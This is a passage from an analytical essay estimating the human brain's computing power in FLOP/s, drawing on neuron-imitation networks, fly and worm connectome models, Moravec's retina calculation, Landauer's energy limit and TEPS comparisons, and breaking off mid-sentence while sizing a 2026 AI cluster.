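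The ELM neuron also suggests what a point neuron lacks. It needed between 10 and 20 internal memories to make accurate predictions, far more than the one or two variables in most simple spiking models. Its accuracy fell sharply when Spieler and colleagues made the combination of inputs less nonlinear, but within a single branch, plain addition was nearly good enough. For this cell, the adequate level of detail seems to lie between a point neuron and a full compartmental model, with computation needs closer to those of the point neuron.

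All of these networks imitate a simulation, which may itself be wrong. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) compares the simulation's error with the network's error in imitating it, for three classes of inhibitory neuron. The network's error was generally not the main reason its output differed from real recordings. Better simulations, or training directly on recordings, might therefore help as much as better imitation.

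### Human and rat neurons

The original cell came from a rat, and human cells are bigger. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* cites an average total dendrite length of 11.6 millimetres for human pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, compared with 5.5 millimetres for rodents. An estimate based on rat cells could therefore be too low.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, turned the imitation test into a measuring instrument. They kept the network fixed at three layers of 128 units, trained it on 12 simulated human neurons and 12 simulated rat neurons, and recorded how badly it did. Their functional complexity index is

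FCI = log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1,000 × (1 − 0.9)),

which is 0 for an AUC of 0.999 and 1 for an AUC of 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The two groups didn't overlap, since the highest rat score was 0.25 and the lowest human score 0.31.

Those averages convert back to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large for human cells, a real difference but less dramatic than it looks on the index. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* also reports that, in a comparison of one human and one rat neuron, the human cell was harder to imitate at every network depth tried.

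Dendritic surface area and the properties of the synapses explain most of the difference. Total dendritic surface area was the best single predictor of the index and accounted for 74% of its variation. The human models also had stronger synapses and NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the species difference shrank considerably but didn't vanish. They also cite a 2022 study that disagrees with the earlier evidence on human NMDA receptors. If that study is right, the difference between human and rat cells is smaller.

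### Why a hard cell to imitate may not be a powerful one

The Hebrew University's press release on this work, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (AlphaGalileo), claims that the harder a neuron is to imitate, "the more computationally powerful that neuron is". *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the same university's brain research centre, equates a single cortical neuron to 600 to 900 artificial point neurons, which is about the number of units in five to seven layers of 128. Multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain gives nearly 10¹⁴ artificial units, but this does not establish that the brain is equivalent to that many.

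This doesn't follow, because how hard a cell is to imitate depends on the imitator as well as the cell. The drop from 10 million parameters to 8,104 is the clearest evidence. Luck in training also affects the index. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the data page for the published version of the human–rat comparison, lists values of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31 for one rat cell, from three training runs that differed only in their random starting points. The worst run would put the rat cell level with the least complex human one. The researchers sensibly dealt with this by using the lowest of the three values for every cell.

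Some of a neuron's behaviour could also be hard for even a large network to predict without being useful, like the exact path of a falling leaf. It could be an accident of the cell's shape and chemistry that has no effect on the rest of the brain or gets averaged out. The imitation tests can't separate this behaviour from the useful part, because they score a network on how well it matches everything the cell does in response to random input.

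The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron could also overstate the neuron's complexity. A pocket calculator's circuit for multiplying eight-digit numbers is small, but a network that had to learn multiplication from examples, and get every digit right, might need to be enormous. A neuron is also less adjustable than a free-standing deep network. Beniaguev and colleagues pointed out that by changing its synapses, a neuron could adjust only the input layer of its equivalent network, while the hidden layers stay fixed.

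Giving the neuron a task is a more direct approach. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes a way to tune the strengths and positions of synapses on a simulated rat layer 5 cell. The tuned cell classified images and sounds far better than a perceptron (a single unit that weighs and adds its inputs) or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved 10-bit parity, which means reporting whether the number of active inputs is odd. It did much worse when the researchers removed the dendritic nonlinearities or collapsed the dendrites.

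This is good evidence that dendrites can do useful computation that a point neuron would miss, but how much is less clear. A standard construction solves 10-bit parity with 11 threshold units, ten that detect "at least one", "at least two" and so on, and one that combines them. So on that task the cell replaces 11 simple units rather than 900, though image and sound classification might justify a larger number. An optimisation algorithm that no brain is known to use also tuned the synapses, so the result shows what such a cell could do with ideal settings.

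There may be no single number of simple neurons equivalent to one complex neuron. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) separately varies the number of memories per neuron, the number of neurons and the wiring in networks of ELM neurons. As its title indicates, the benefit of a wiring pattern depends on how much each neuron can do.

### Flies with simple neurons

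Scientists can test whole circuits in brains small enough to map every connection. Shiu and colleagues (2024) used the fruit fly's connectome, or wiring diagram, to model over 127,000 neurons, nearly the whole brain. They modeled every cell as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with the same settings. The number of synapses between two cells determined the strength of their connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

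The model leaves out almost everything described in the previous sections, including dendrites, varied ion channels and learning. Even so, when the researchers activated its taste neurons, it correctly predicted many of the cells that take part in feeding. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) counts the model's results for both the feeding and grooming circuits as successfully checked against real flies. Schons led the survey that the guide summarises, and Shiu was one of the survey's co-authors.

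Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model neurons were even simpler in one respect, because they had a voltage that rose and fell but no spikes. The researchers took the wiring from the connectome and set the unknown properties of each cell type by training the network to detect motion in video. The network's predictions agreed with results from 26 experimental studies, although it had not been trained on recordings from neurons.

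These results are impressive for simple neurons, but the tests were fairly easy. Predicting which cells respond to sugar is easier than predicting when each one spikes, and a reflex-like circuit may not depend on the internal states that make a hungry fly behave differently from a fed one. In the visual model, training could also have adjusted the simple neurons to compensate for missing detail. Neither model controls a fly's body. A detailed virtual fly body, NeuroMechFly, can walk, groom and steer by sight, but as of late 2025 its movements came from bio-inspired control methods, and Schons described connecting it to simulated neurons as a future plan.

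In a larger comparison, Billeh and colleagues (2020) built two models of part of the mouse visual cortex with the same connections, one using about 52,000 detailed biophysical neurons and the other using point neurons. After tuning, the two models produced similar distributions of firing rates. Few other studies have changed the level of neural detail while holding the wiring constant. However, firing rates are a coarse measure, because a cortex could have normal rates without computing anything sensible.

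### The worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, so critics of brain emulation often ask why there is still no convincing digital worm four decades later. In the 2010s, the OpenWorm project combined the wiring diagram with models of ion channels and a simulated body. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, lets the simulated nervous system and body influence each other as the worm moves. Schons calls the resulting behaviour limited and often inaccurate, but notes that the projects had little funding.

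Computing power can't be the reason. If each neuron in the worm needed the 10-million-parameter network that imitates a rat's pyramidal cell, the whole nervous system would take

302 × 10⁷ × 2 × 1,000 = 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s,

which is about 6% of a single V100.

The trouble is mostly missing information. A wiring diagram lists the synapses but not their strengths, and in the worm it often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Many of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so the standard simple model doesn't fit them. The worm's neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells and don't appear in the diagram. By Schons's count, the best recordings so far cover about half of the worm's neurons.

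The worm is therefore a good reason not to assume that wiring plus generic neurons will reproduce an animal. In a nervous system this small, individual cells have specialised jobs, and an error in one may spoil a whole behaviour. The worm is weaker evidence that B is high, because a model may need accurate cell properties without needing many operations to compute them, just as a correct synaptic weight takes no more arithmetic than a wrong one.

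*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) starts from the fact that many different combinations of ion channel densities make a neuron fire in nearly the same way. These combinations share a few feedback properties, each acting on its own timescale. If that holds widely, a modeller could replace a long list of channels with a short list of feedback terms, though finding the right values would still take careful measurement.

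### A microprocessor at two levels of detail

We know which level of description is adequate for a computer chip, but not for a brain. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502 chip, which has 3,510 transistors, as it ran three video games. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time, mapped connections and looked for patterns in activity. Some transistors were essential for only one game, which in a brain might have suggested a "Donkey Kong neuron". But these transistors performed basic functions that the other games happened not to need.

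The same chip shows where the million-fold slow-down of a transistor-level simulation comes from. At the chip's speed of a million cycles per second, updating every transistor once per cycle takes

3,510 × 10⁶ = 3.5 × 10⁹ transistor updates per second.

A typical 6502 instruction takes about four cycles, so the chip executes around 250,000 instructions per second. Simulating each instruction required 14,000 transistor updates, and each update was slow. A modern computer spent a million cycles simulating each 6502 cycle, or about 285 per transistor. Each 6502 instruction therefore took about 4 million of the modern computer's cycles.

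An emulator that works at the level of instructions can ignore the transistors. It reads an instruction, looks up what it does, and changes a few stored numbers. The game plays the same, and if each instruction takes 50 of the modern computer's cycles, the transistor simulation needs 80,000 times as much computation as the emulator.

There are good reasons to doubt that neurons are like this, with ion channels in the role of transistors. Engineers designed the 6502 so that small variations in voltage would not affect its output, and they wrote a manual that lists its instructions. Nothing required evolution to keep the levels of a brain separate. If a leaky channel or a stray chemical improved behaviour, natural selection could preserve it. If the analogy does hold, the high estimates for the brain come mostly from simulating it at the wrong level.

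Some programmers relied on useful 6502 instruction codes that the manual didn't document, so an emulator that followed only the official list would fail on their programs. A brain may likewise rely on many details that a simple description would omit. The analogy also exaggerates how much computation a simplified model of the brain could avoid, because most of a 6502's transistors contribute little to any particular instruction, while the brain's neurons all work in parallel and their energy use has been subject to natural selection.

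The brain has something a little like the chip's clean boundary, since most fast signals between distant neurons are spikes, which either occur or don't. A model can therefore plausibly leave out much of what happens inside the cell, but it takes experiments like the ones on the pyramidal cell to find out how much.

### Slow signals and varied cells

Some of the strongest arguments for biological detail involve neuromodulators, chemicals that spread widely through the brain and change how groups of neurons respond. The neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy, quoted in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, calls them "the master switches in the brain". A model without them might fail badly, but including them could take little computation because they act over seconds to minutes. If a model stored ten chemical levels for each of 10¹¹ neurons and updated each level once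 per second using ten operations, it would need 10¹³ FLOP/s for this, a hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate.

Much the same is true of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, to the extent that their signals are slow. Simulating variety among neurons takes even less computation, because giving each neuron its own setting adds memory but hardly any arithmetic. In preliminary work, Ramaswamy's team found that artificial networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. If learning depends on changing many properties inside each dendrite, and not just one weight per synapse, a simplified cell might behave correctly for an hour but then fail to learn as the real one would. None of the imitation experiments tested for this, since the simulated cells did not change.

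### Who has to prove what

The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to start from one of two positions. Some would use a simple model until someone shows that it is inadequate, while others would assume that the full biophysics matters until someone shows that a model can do without it. People who start from different positions can reach very different estimates from the same experiment.

The best case for starting with simple units is that they have worked well so far. They predicted circuit responses in the fly, and artificial networks built from even cruder units now outperform people at many cognitive tasks. Brains also keep working when temperatures change, cells die and synapses randomly fail to transmit, so they can't depend on every microscopic detail being exactly right. And a modeller who starts from full biophysics has no obvious place to stop, because the argument for including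 ion channels applies equally well to the proteins that form them.

The case for starting with the biophysics is that modellers chose their simplifications largely for convenience. They left out dendrites because they were hard to measure and took a lot of computation to simulate, and experimenters later found that dendrites do interesting things. Nobody has yet built a simple model that reproduces the full behaviour of any animal, even the worm. The success of artificial networks shows that simple units can perform many of the brain's tasks, but not how many of those units would replace one neuron.

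Neither position should be accepted by default, and the burden of proof should depend on the claim. Someone who says that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is *enough* to match the brain needs evidence that neuron models requiring little computation are adequate. The work on the fly and the ELM neuron provides some, but the least computationally demanding model that imitates a pyramidal cell well still implies a figure a few hundred times higher for the cortex alone. Someone who says that the brain *requires* 10²² FLOP/s has to rule out every model that needs less computation, which looks much harder now that about 8,000 parameters can do what seemed to take 10 million.

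## Estimates from the retina, energy use and communication

Researchers can estimate the brain's computing power without deciding how much of a neuron to model. They can start from a task that both a machine and part of the brain can do, from the energy the brain uses, or from the rate at which signals move around it. These methods have produced figures from 10¹² to 10²² operations per second, and their assumptions are as debatable as the ones they avoid.

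### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a convenient place to start because researchers understand its function fairly well, and robot vision programs do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, used it in place of his 1976 comparison with the PDP-10. He kept the optic nerve's million fibres and the rate of ten images per second. Each fibre signals an edge or motion in one patch of the image, and robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. A computer that matches the retina therefore needs

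10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

He then took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, a thirteenth of what Izhikevich's compact spiking model uses. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without simulating individual neurons.

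### Scaling from the retina to the brain

Moravec used a figure of a billion operations per second for the retina in both of his estimates for the brain, but he changed how he scaled it up. He recalled in 2004 that his 1980s estimate of 10 trillion operations per second came from scaling by the number of neurons, which implies a factor of 10,000. For the later book he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the factor to 100,000 and the estimate to 100 trillion.

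Neuron counts don't clearly support 10,000 either. The 1998 text gives 100 billion neurons for the brain and 100 million for the retina, a ratio of 1,000. Leaving out the retina's light receptors, which are most of its cells, brings the ratio closer to 10,000. Carlsmith collected factors based on several other measures, and the table applies them to Moravec's 10⁹.

| Basis for scaling | Brain divided by retina | Whole brain, operations per second |
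|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² |
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |

The range for volume is wide because the sources disagree about the size of a retina. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Sarpeshkar used 25 square centimetres and 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres. Neither area looks right, because an eyeball about 24 millimetres across has an inner surface of 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines more than half of it. With an area of 12 square centimetres and either thickness, the brain has 2,500 to 8,000 times the volume of the retina. Moravec's method then gives 2.5 × 10¹² to 8 × 10¹² instructions per second, 12 to 40 times less than he published.

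Anders Sandberg objected to using volume as the basis, arguing that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure, and preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that neurons can evolve to be smaller and more numerous while using the same total energy and material, so the amount of tissue is a better measure of computing power than the number of cells.

### Is the retina typical, and is that all it does?

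Moravec's calculation covers only edges and motion, but the retina does more. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and helps suppress vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. It also adjusts to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day, although a spiking neuron can represent only about two. Moravec's rate of ten images per second may also be too low, since people can detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, as he acknowledged.

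Some of these additions seem to need little computation. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, said that a model with three variables can capture the adjustment to light. Using 50 images per second would multiply the total by five. But there is no complete list of what the retina computes, so nobody can add up the missing items.

The assumption that other tissue needs as much computation as the retina could be wrong in either direction. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer connections and feedback loops. If learning or feedback takes a lot of computation, scaling up from the retina gives too low a figure. Moravec argued instead that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average tissue, because vision is so important to survival. Meister did not consider the retina particularly simple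 compared with other circuits, and thought it might contain a hundred types of cell.

### Deep networks that predict retinal signals

More recent models of the retina use far more computation than Moravec estimated. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network to predict the output of salamander ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own repeated responses. Batty and colleagues (2017) used a two-layer recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next, to model primate cells. It captured around 80% of the explainable variation in their responses.

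Carlsmith estimated how much computation these networks would need for a whole retina. The salamander network takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to predict one cell for one second, but most of those operations are in early layers that many cells can share. Predicting 2,500 cells at once would take only 2.24 × 10¹⁰ operations, or about 9 million per cell. For a million ganglion cells, that is roughly 10¹³ FLOP/s. Without sharing, it would be 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the estimate depends heavily on sharing these layers, which nobody has tested at full scale. The primate network takes about 10⁵ operations for every 0.83 milliseconds. Assuming one network per cell, a whole retina would need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

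Multiplying by the same factors of 1,000 to 1,000,000 gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Most of this range is above the 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith got by counting synaptic events. And these networks are still incomplete. Their inputs were black-and-white images of 50 by 50 points or fewer, from a narrow set of scenes, and they did not adapt to changing light.

There are reasons to think the networks use more computation than they need, though. If they don't, the functions Moravec left out must need at least 10,000 times as much computation as edges and motion together, which Carlsmith found somewhat surprising. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, runs ten times per second on about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network needs. Classifiers like it typically take colour images with 60 times as many input values as the salamander network, and they also identify the object.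 The salamander network makes a prediction every 10 milliseconds instead of every 100, which accounts for some of the difference. It also has to reproduce a cell's firing in detail, while Moravec counted only detecting edges and motion. Later networks that imitate pyramidal cells matched the accuracy of earlier ones with a tiny fraction of the parameters, which suggests that the retina networks could be made smaller too.

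### The visual cortex and other AI comparisons

The same approach works, in principle, for any ability that a machine shares with the brain. If the machine needs F operations per second, would have to be q times larger to match people fully, and does a job that takes up a fraction p of the brain's capacity, then

B = F × q / p.

Carlsmith applied this to image classification. EfficientNet-B2 includes the correct label among its five guesses for about 95% of the pictures in a standard test, about as often as a careful human tester. It uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise roughly ten images per second, so F is about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The other two inputs are much harder to choose.

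| Case | Share of the brain's capacity, p | Increase to match people, q | B, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle: 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High: 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

V1 is the primary visual cortex, where much of the early visual processing takes place. The tenfold increase accounts for the optic nerve having a million fibres, while a typical classifier takes about 150,000 input values. The hundredfold increase is roughly the extra computation needed to run a larger model that handles unfamiliar photographs better. Carlsmith admitted that he had more or less made up the factor of 1,000.

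The comparison has some basis, because networks trained only to classify pictures predict the activity of visual neurons better than earlier models did. One accounted for about half of the explainable variation in monkey V1. But V1 does much else, and in mice its activity also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. When researchers recorded from 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture on the screen explained more than 15% of the variation in activity for only about half of them.

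Carlsmith is unsure whether the question has an answer at all, even one as cautious-sounding as "at least a millionth". He compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The estimates also depend on the choice of task. A leading program for locating several objects in a picture used about 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2, and starting from that program would raise every row by the same factor unless p rose as well.

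K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made similar comparisons in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Carlsmith lists two of them, along with an older comparison by Kurzweil.

| Task and system | Machine, operations per second | Assumed share of the brain | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, Deep Speech 2 (Drexler) | 10⁹ | More than 0.1% | Less than 10¹² |
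| Translation at one sentence per second, Google (Drexler) | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |
| Locating sounds, work by Lloyd Watts (Kurzweil) | 10¹¹ | 0.1% | 10¹⁴ |

Drexler concluded that a machine performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity" (quoted by AI Impacts). Based on his two examples, the machine would have at least 100 times the brain's capacity.

These low figures may partly reflect which tasks Drexler could choose from. Machines tend to succeed first at tasks that need little computation, so a list of their early successes will make the brain look easy to match. The systems he used date from 2015 and 2016. His method also uses the brain's effort to judge how hard a task is, which can be badly misleading. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head occupies a good part of the brain for some time, while a computer does it in one operation. Recognising speech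 is a fairer test because human brains evolved to do it.

Chess is a doubtful test for the same reason. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, cited Deep Blue in support of his retina estimate. Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the same paper puts human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 100 trillion of his estimate for the brain. If efficiency can vary that much between tasks, a thirtieth is just the value that makes the two estimates agree.

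### The energy ceiling

Physics limits what a brain could compute, however its parts work. Some of these limits are far too high to be useful. Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. Rolf Landauer's earlier limit on the energy needed to erase information is more useful here.

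To erase a bit is to put it in the same state whether it was 0 or 1 before. Two possible pasts then lead to one present, so the computer's entropy falls (entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in). Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the computer loses, and the computer pays for this by giving off heat. The minimum per bit is

E = k × T × ln 2,

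where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. For a brain at 310 kelvin,

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which would pay for at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second,

or roughly 10²². Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10²² is higher because he used less than half as much energy per bit. A stricter budget lowers the limit a little. If the brain uses only 10 watts, and 40% of that goes on upkeep such as making proteins, the limit is 2 × 10²¹.

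An arithmetic operation normally erases several bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result erases at least eight bits, so 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second would allow at most about 9 × 10²⁰ such additions per second. The most efficient digital multipliers in one comparison erased 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which would reduce the limit to around 10¹⁹ operations per second.

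These are all upper limits. The brain could reach them only if it used all its energy to erase bits with perfect efficiency, and it is far less efficient than that. One cortical spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, according to Lennie's figures. Each molecule releases about 25 kT, so a spike uses 6 × 10¹⁰ kT, enough to erase about 90 billion bits at Landauer's limit. Even if a spike delivers a signal to 10,000 synapses, each signal uses enough energy to erase about 9 million bits. Computers are also inefficient, and a V100 uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for every floating point operation.

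Although the energy limit is only a ceiling, it can rule out high estimates of the brain's computation. For El Capitan to be a million-fold behind, the brain would have to perform 1.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, about 250 times that limit. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for simulating metabolites, protein complexes and single molecules also exceed the limit, but they don't contradict it, because simulating a physical process can take far more operations than the process itself carries out.

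### Objections to the energy argument

Landauer's principle limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, but a computation need not erase any. If a computer multiplies two nonzero numbers and keeps one of them with the product, it can recover the other, so no information is lost. In theory, any computation can be done without erasure, using modestly more time and memory. Finding the two prime factors of a large number requires no erasure in principle, because multiplying the factors gives back the original number, but it may take an enormous number of operations.

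Deriving a limit on FLOP/s from the energy limit therefore requires two more premises. The brain's smallest useful operations must erase an average of at least one bit each, and one floating point operation must be enough to replace each one. Carlsmith found both premises plausible, as did the physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. To dodge a rock, a person has to reduce the light from trillions of photons to a choice between left and right.

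Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought that some processes in the brain might come close to wasting no energy. Most of what biologists know about the brain makes this seem unlikely on a large scale. A nearly reversible machine needs extraordinarily precise engineering, but the brain is warm and noisy and relies on the diffusion of chemicals, which always increases entropy.

But that reply is an argument about the brain's hardware, and it barely depends on Landauer's limit. Paul Christiano reasoned directly from the brain's energy supply. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP to do as much useful computing as one floating point operation. A 20-watt brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ of these molecules per second, so 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. This limit is tighter than Landauer's, but it depends on one expert's judgement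 about how much computing ATP can power. Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that matching the brain requires more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but he did not regard the limit as certain.

### Communication and traversed edges

Communication may limit brains as it limits large simulations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) compares brains with computers using traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the benchmark behind this unit, a computer starts at one point in a huge random network and works outwards along every link, and its score is the number of links it follows per second. The brain can't run the benchmark, but it is also a network. AI Impacts treated each neuron as a point, each synapse as a link, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain scores

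1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The American supercomputer Sequoia had the highest score of any machine in late 2014, at 2.4 × 10¹³. The brain's estimated score ranged from slightly below Sequoia's to 27 times as high.

To turn TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they performed between 500 and 600 floating point operations for every link they could traverse. Applying a ratio of about 526 to the brain gives

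1.8 × 10¹³ × 526 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 526 ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

or roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

The traversal count is a fairly reasonable rough measure. The benchmark's networks have only about 32 links per point, against several thousand for a neuron, but AI Impacts argued that the total number of links matters more. Many of the brain's connections may be short, which would make them easier for a computer to handle than random ones. A spike may carry more information than a traversal, though one of the researchers expected this to make less than a factor of two difference.

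The conversion to FLOP/s is much weaker. AI Impacts did not investigate whether brains have a similar ratio of arithmetic to communication to supercomputers, and there is no strong reason why they should. Engineers chose the ratio in supercomputers to suit the programs they wanted to run and the prices of the parts, and it keeps changing. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues reported for arithmetic, memory and connections, machines built twelve years later would have 40 to 100 times as much arithmetic for the same amount of communication. Repeating the conversion with those machines would make the same brain look 40 to 100 times as powerful.

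Christiano suggested a simpler version of the argument. If two machines are about equally good at communication, and nothing else is known about them, the best guess is that they are about equally good at arithmetic. By his rough figures, a V100 moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain, so the brain might be equivalent to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Comparing memory instead gives a much higher estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the combined speed of the 3,000 to 30,000 V100s needed to store one byte per synapse.

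Moravec had used memory this way too. He observed that computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, and that a brain with 100 trillion one-byte synapses would hold 100 million megabytes, which matched his estimate of 100 million MIPS. A V100 has about 3,000 times less memory for its speed than those computers had. At the V100's ratio, the same synapses would imply 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the match depended on the ratio of memory to speed in the computers of his day.

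### Agreement with the synapse counts

Most of these results overlap with Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but some of them reuse its inputs.

| Method | Result, operations per second | What it shares with counting synaptic events |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, edges and motion | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | The synapse count, if used for scaling |
| Retina, deep networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | The synapse count, if used for scaling |
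| Visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | No direct input |
| Drexler's two tasks | 10¹² to 10¹³ | No direct input |
| Landauer's limit | At most 7 × 10²¹ | Energy use, which also limits the firing rate |
| TEPS conversion | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | The synapse count and the firing rate |

AI Impacts calculated its TEPS figure by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate, so the conversion uses the formula B = S × f × c again, with c set to 526 by the design of supercomputers. The result was almost bound to be close to the other estimates based on synapse counts, and its agreement with them adds almost no evidence. AI Impacts described its communication measure as a relatively independent complement to estimates of computation, which might be true if it had measured the brain's actual traffic.

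The visual cortex estimate uses different inputs, but Carlsmith picked the two that matter most, and his low and high cases differ by a factor of up to 30,000. A range that wide was likely to overlap with the synapse-based range, which covers four orders of magnitude. He treated the visual cortex estimate as weak evidence that the synapse-based range isn't much too low, which seems about right. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ requires assuming that even 1% of V1 does the work of more than a thousand copies of EfficientNet-B2.

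Moravec's retina calculation and Drexler's comparisons are more independent, since neither needs a firing rate or a figure for the computation per synaptic event. Both point to the lower half of Carlsmith's range or below it. The deep networks that predict retinal signals are equally independent of synaptic events, but they point to the top of the range or above it. The two retina estimates use the same tissue and scaling factors, yet they differ by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 because Moravec wanted a program that detects edges and motion, while the later researchers wanted one that predicts what each cell will do.

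## The computer side of the ratio and the size of the gap in 2026

Carlsmith's range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, but computers vary far more. A PDP-10 and the largest AI cluster of late 2026 are more than fifteen orders of magnitude apart. Even among machines on sale or in use today, replacing a gaming PC with that cluster changes the capacity gap by a factor of almost 30 million.

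### Six machines from 1976 to 2026

The two oldest machines are measured in instructions per second. The PDP-10 ran about a million, and a personal computer from around 1999 ran about a billion. Counting each instruction as one operation is crude, but an error of a few-fold hardly matters over a range this wide.

For a consumer device, a reasonable choice is the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming PCs that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched in 2025 at $1,999. It has 21,760 arithmetic cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle, at 2.41 billion cycles per second:

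21,760 × 2 × 2.41 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2026, the Rubin, peaks at 17.5 petaflop/s (1.75 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) in the 8-bit arithmetic used to train AI models, according to Tom's Hardware.

The fastest scientific supercomputer is LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that ran the 2026 simulation of a human brain. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed in the June ranking as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place in November with the same score.

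The largest AI cluster is much harder to measure because its owner doesn't publish a specification. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives the title to Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, and puts its capacity at 1,475,000 "H100-equivalents". The H100 is an older NVIDIA chip, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* values it at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The total is therefore

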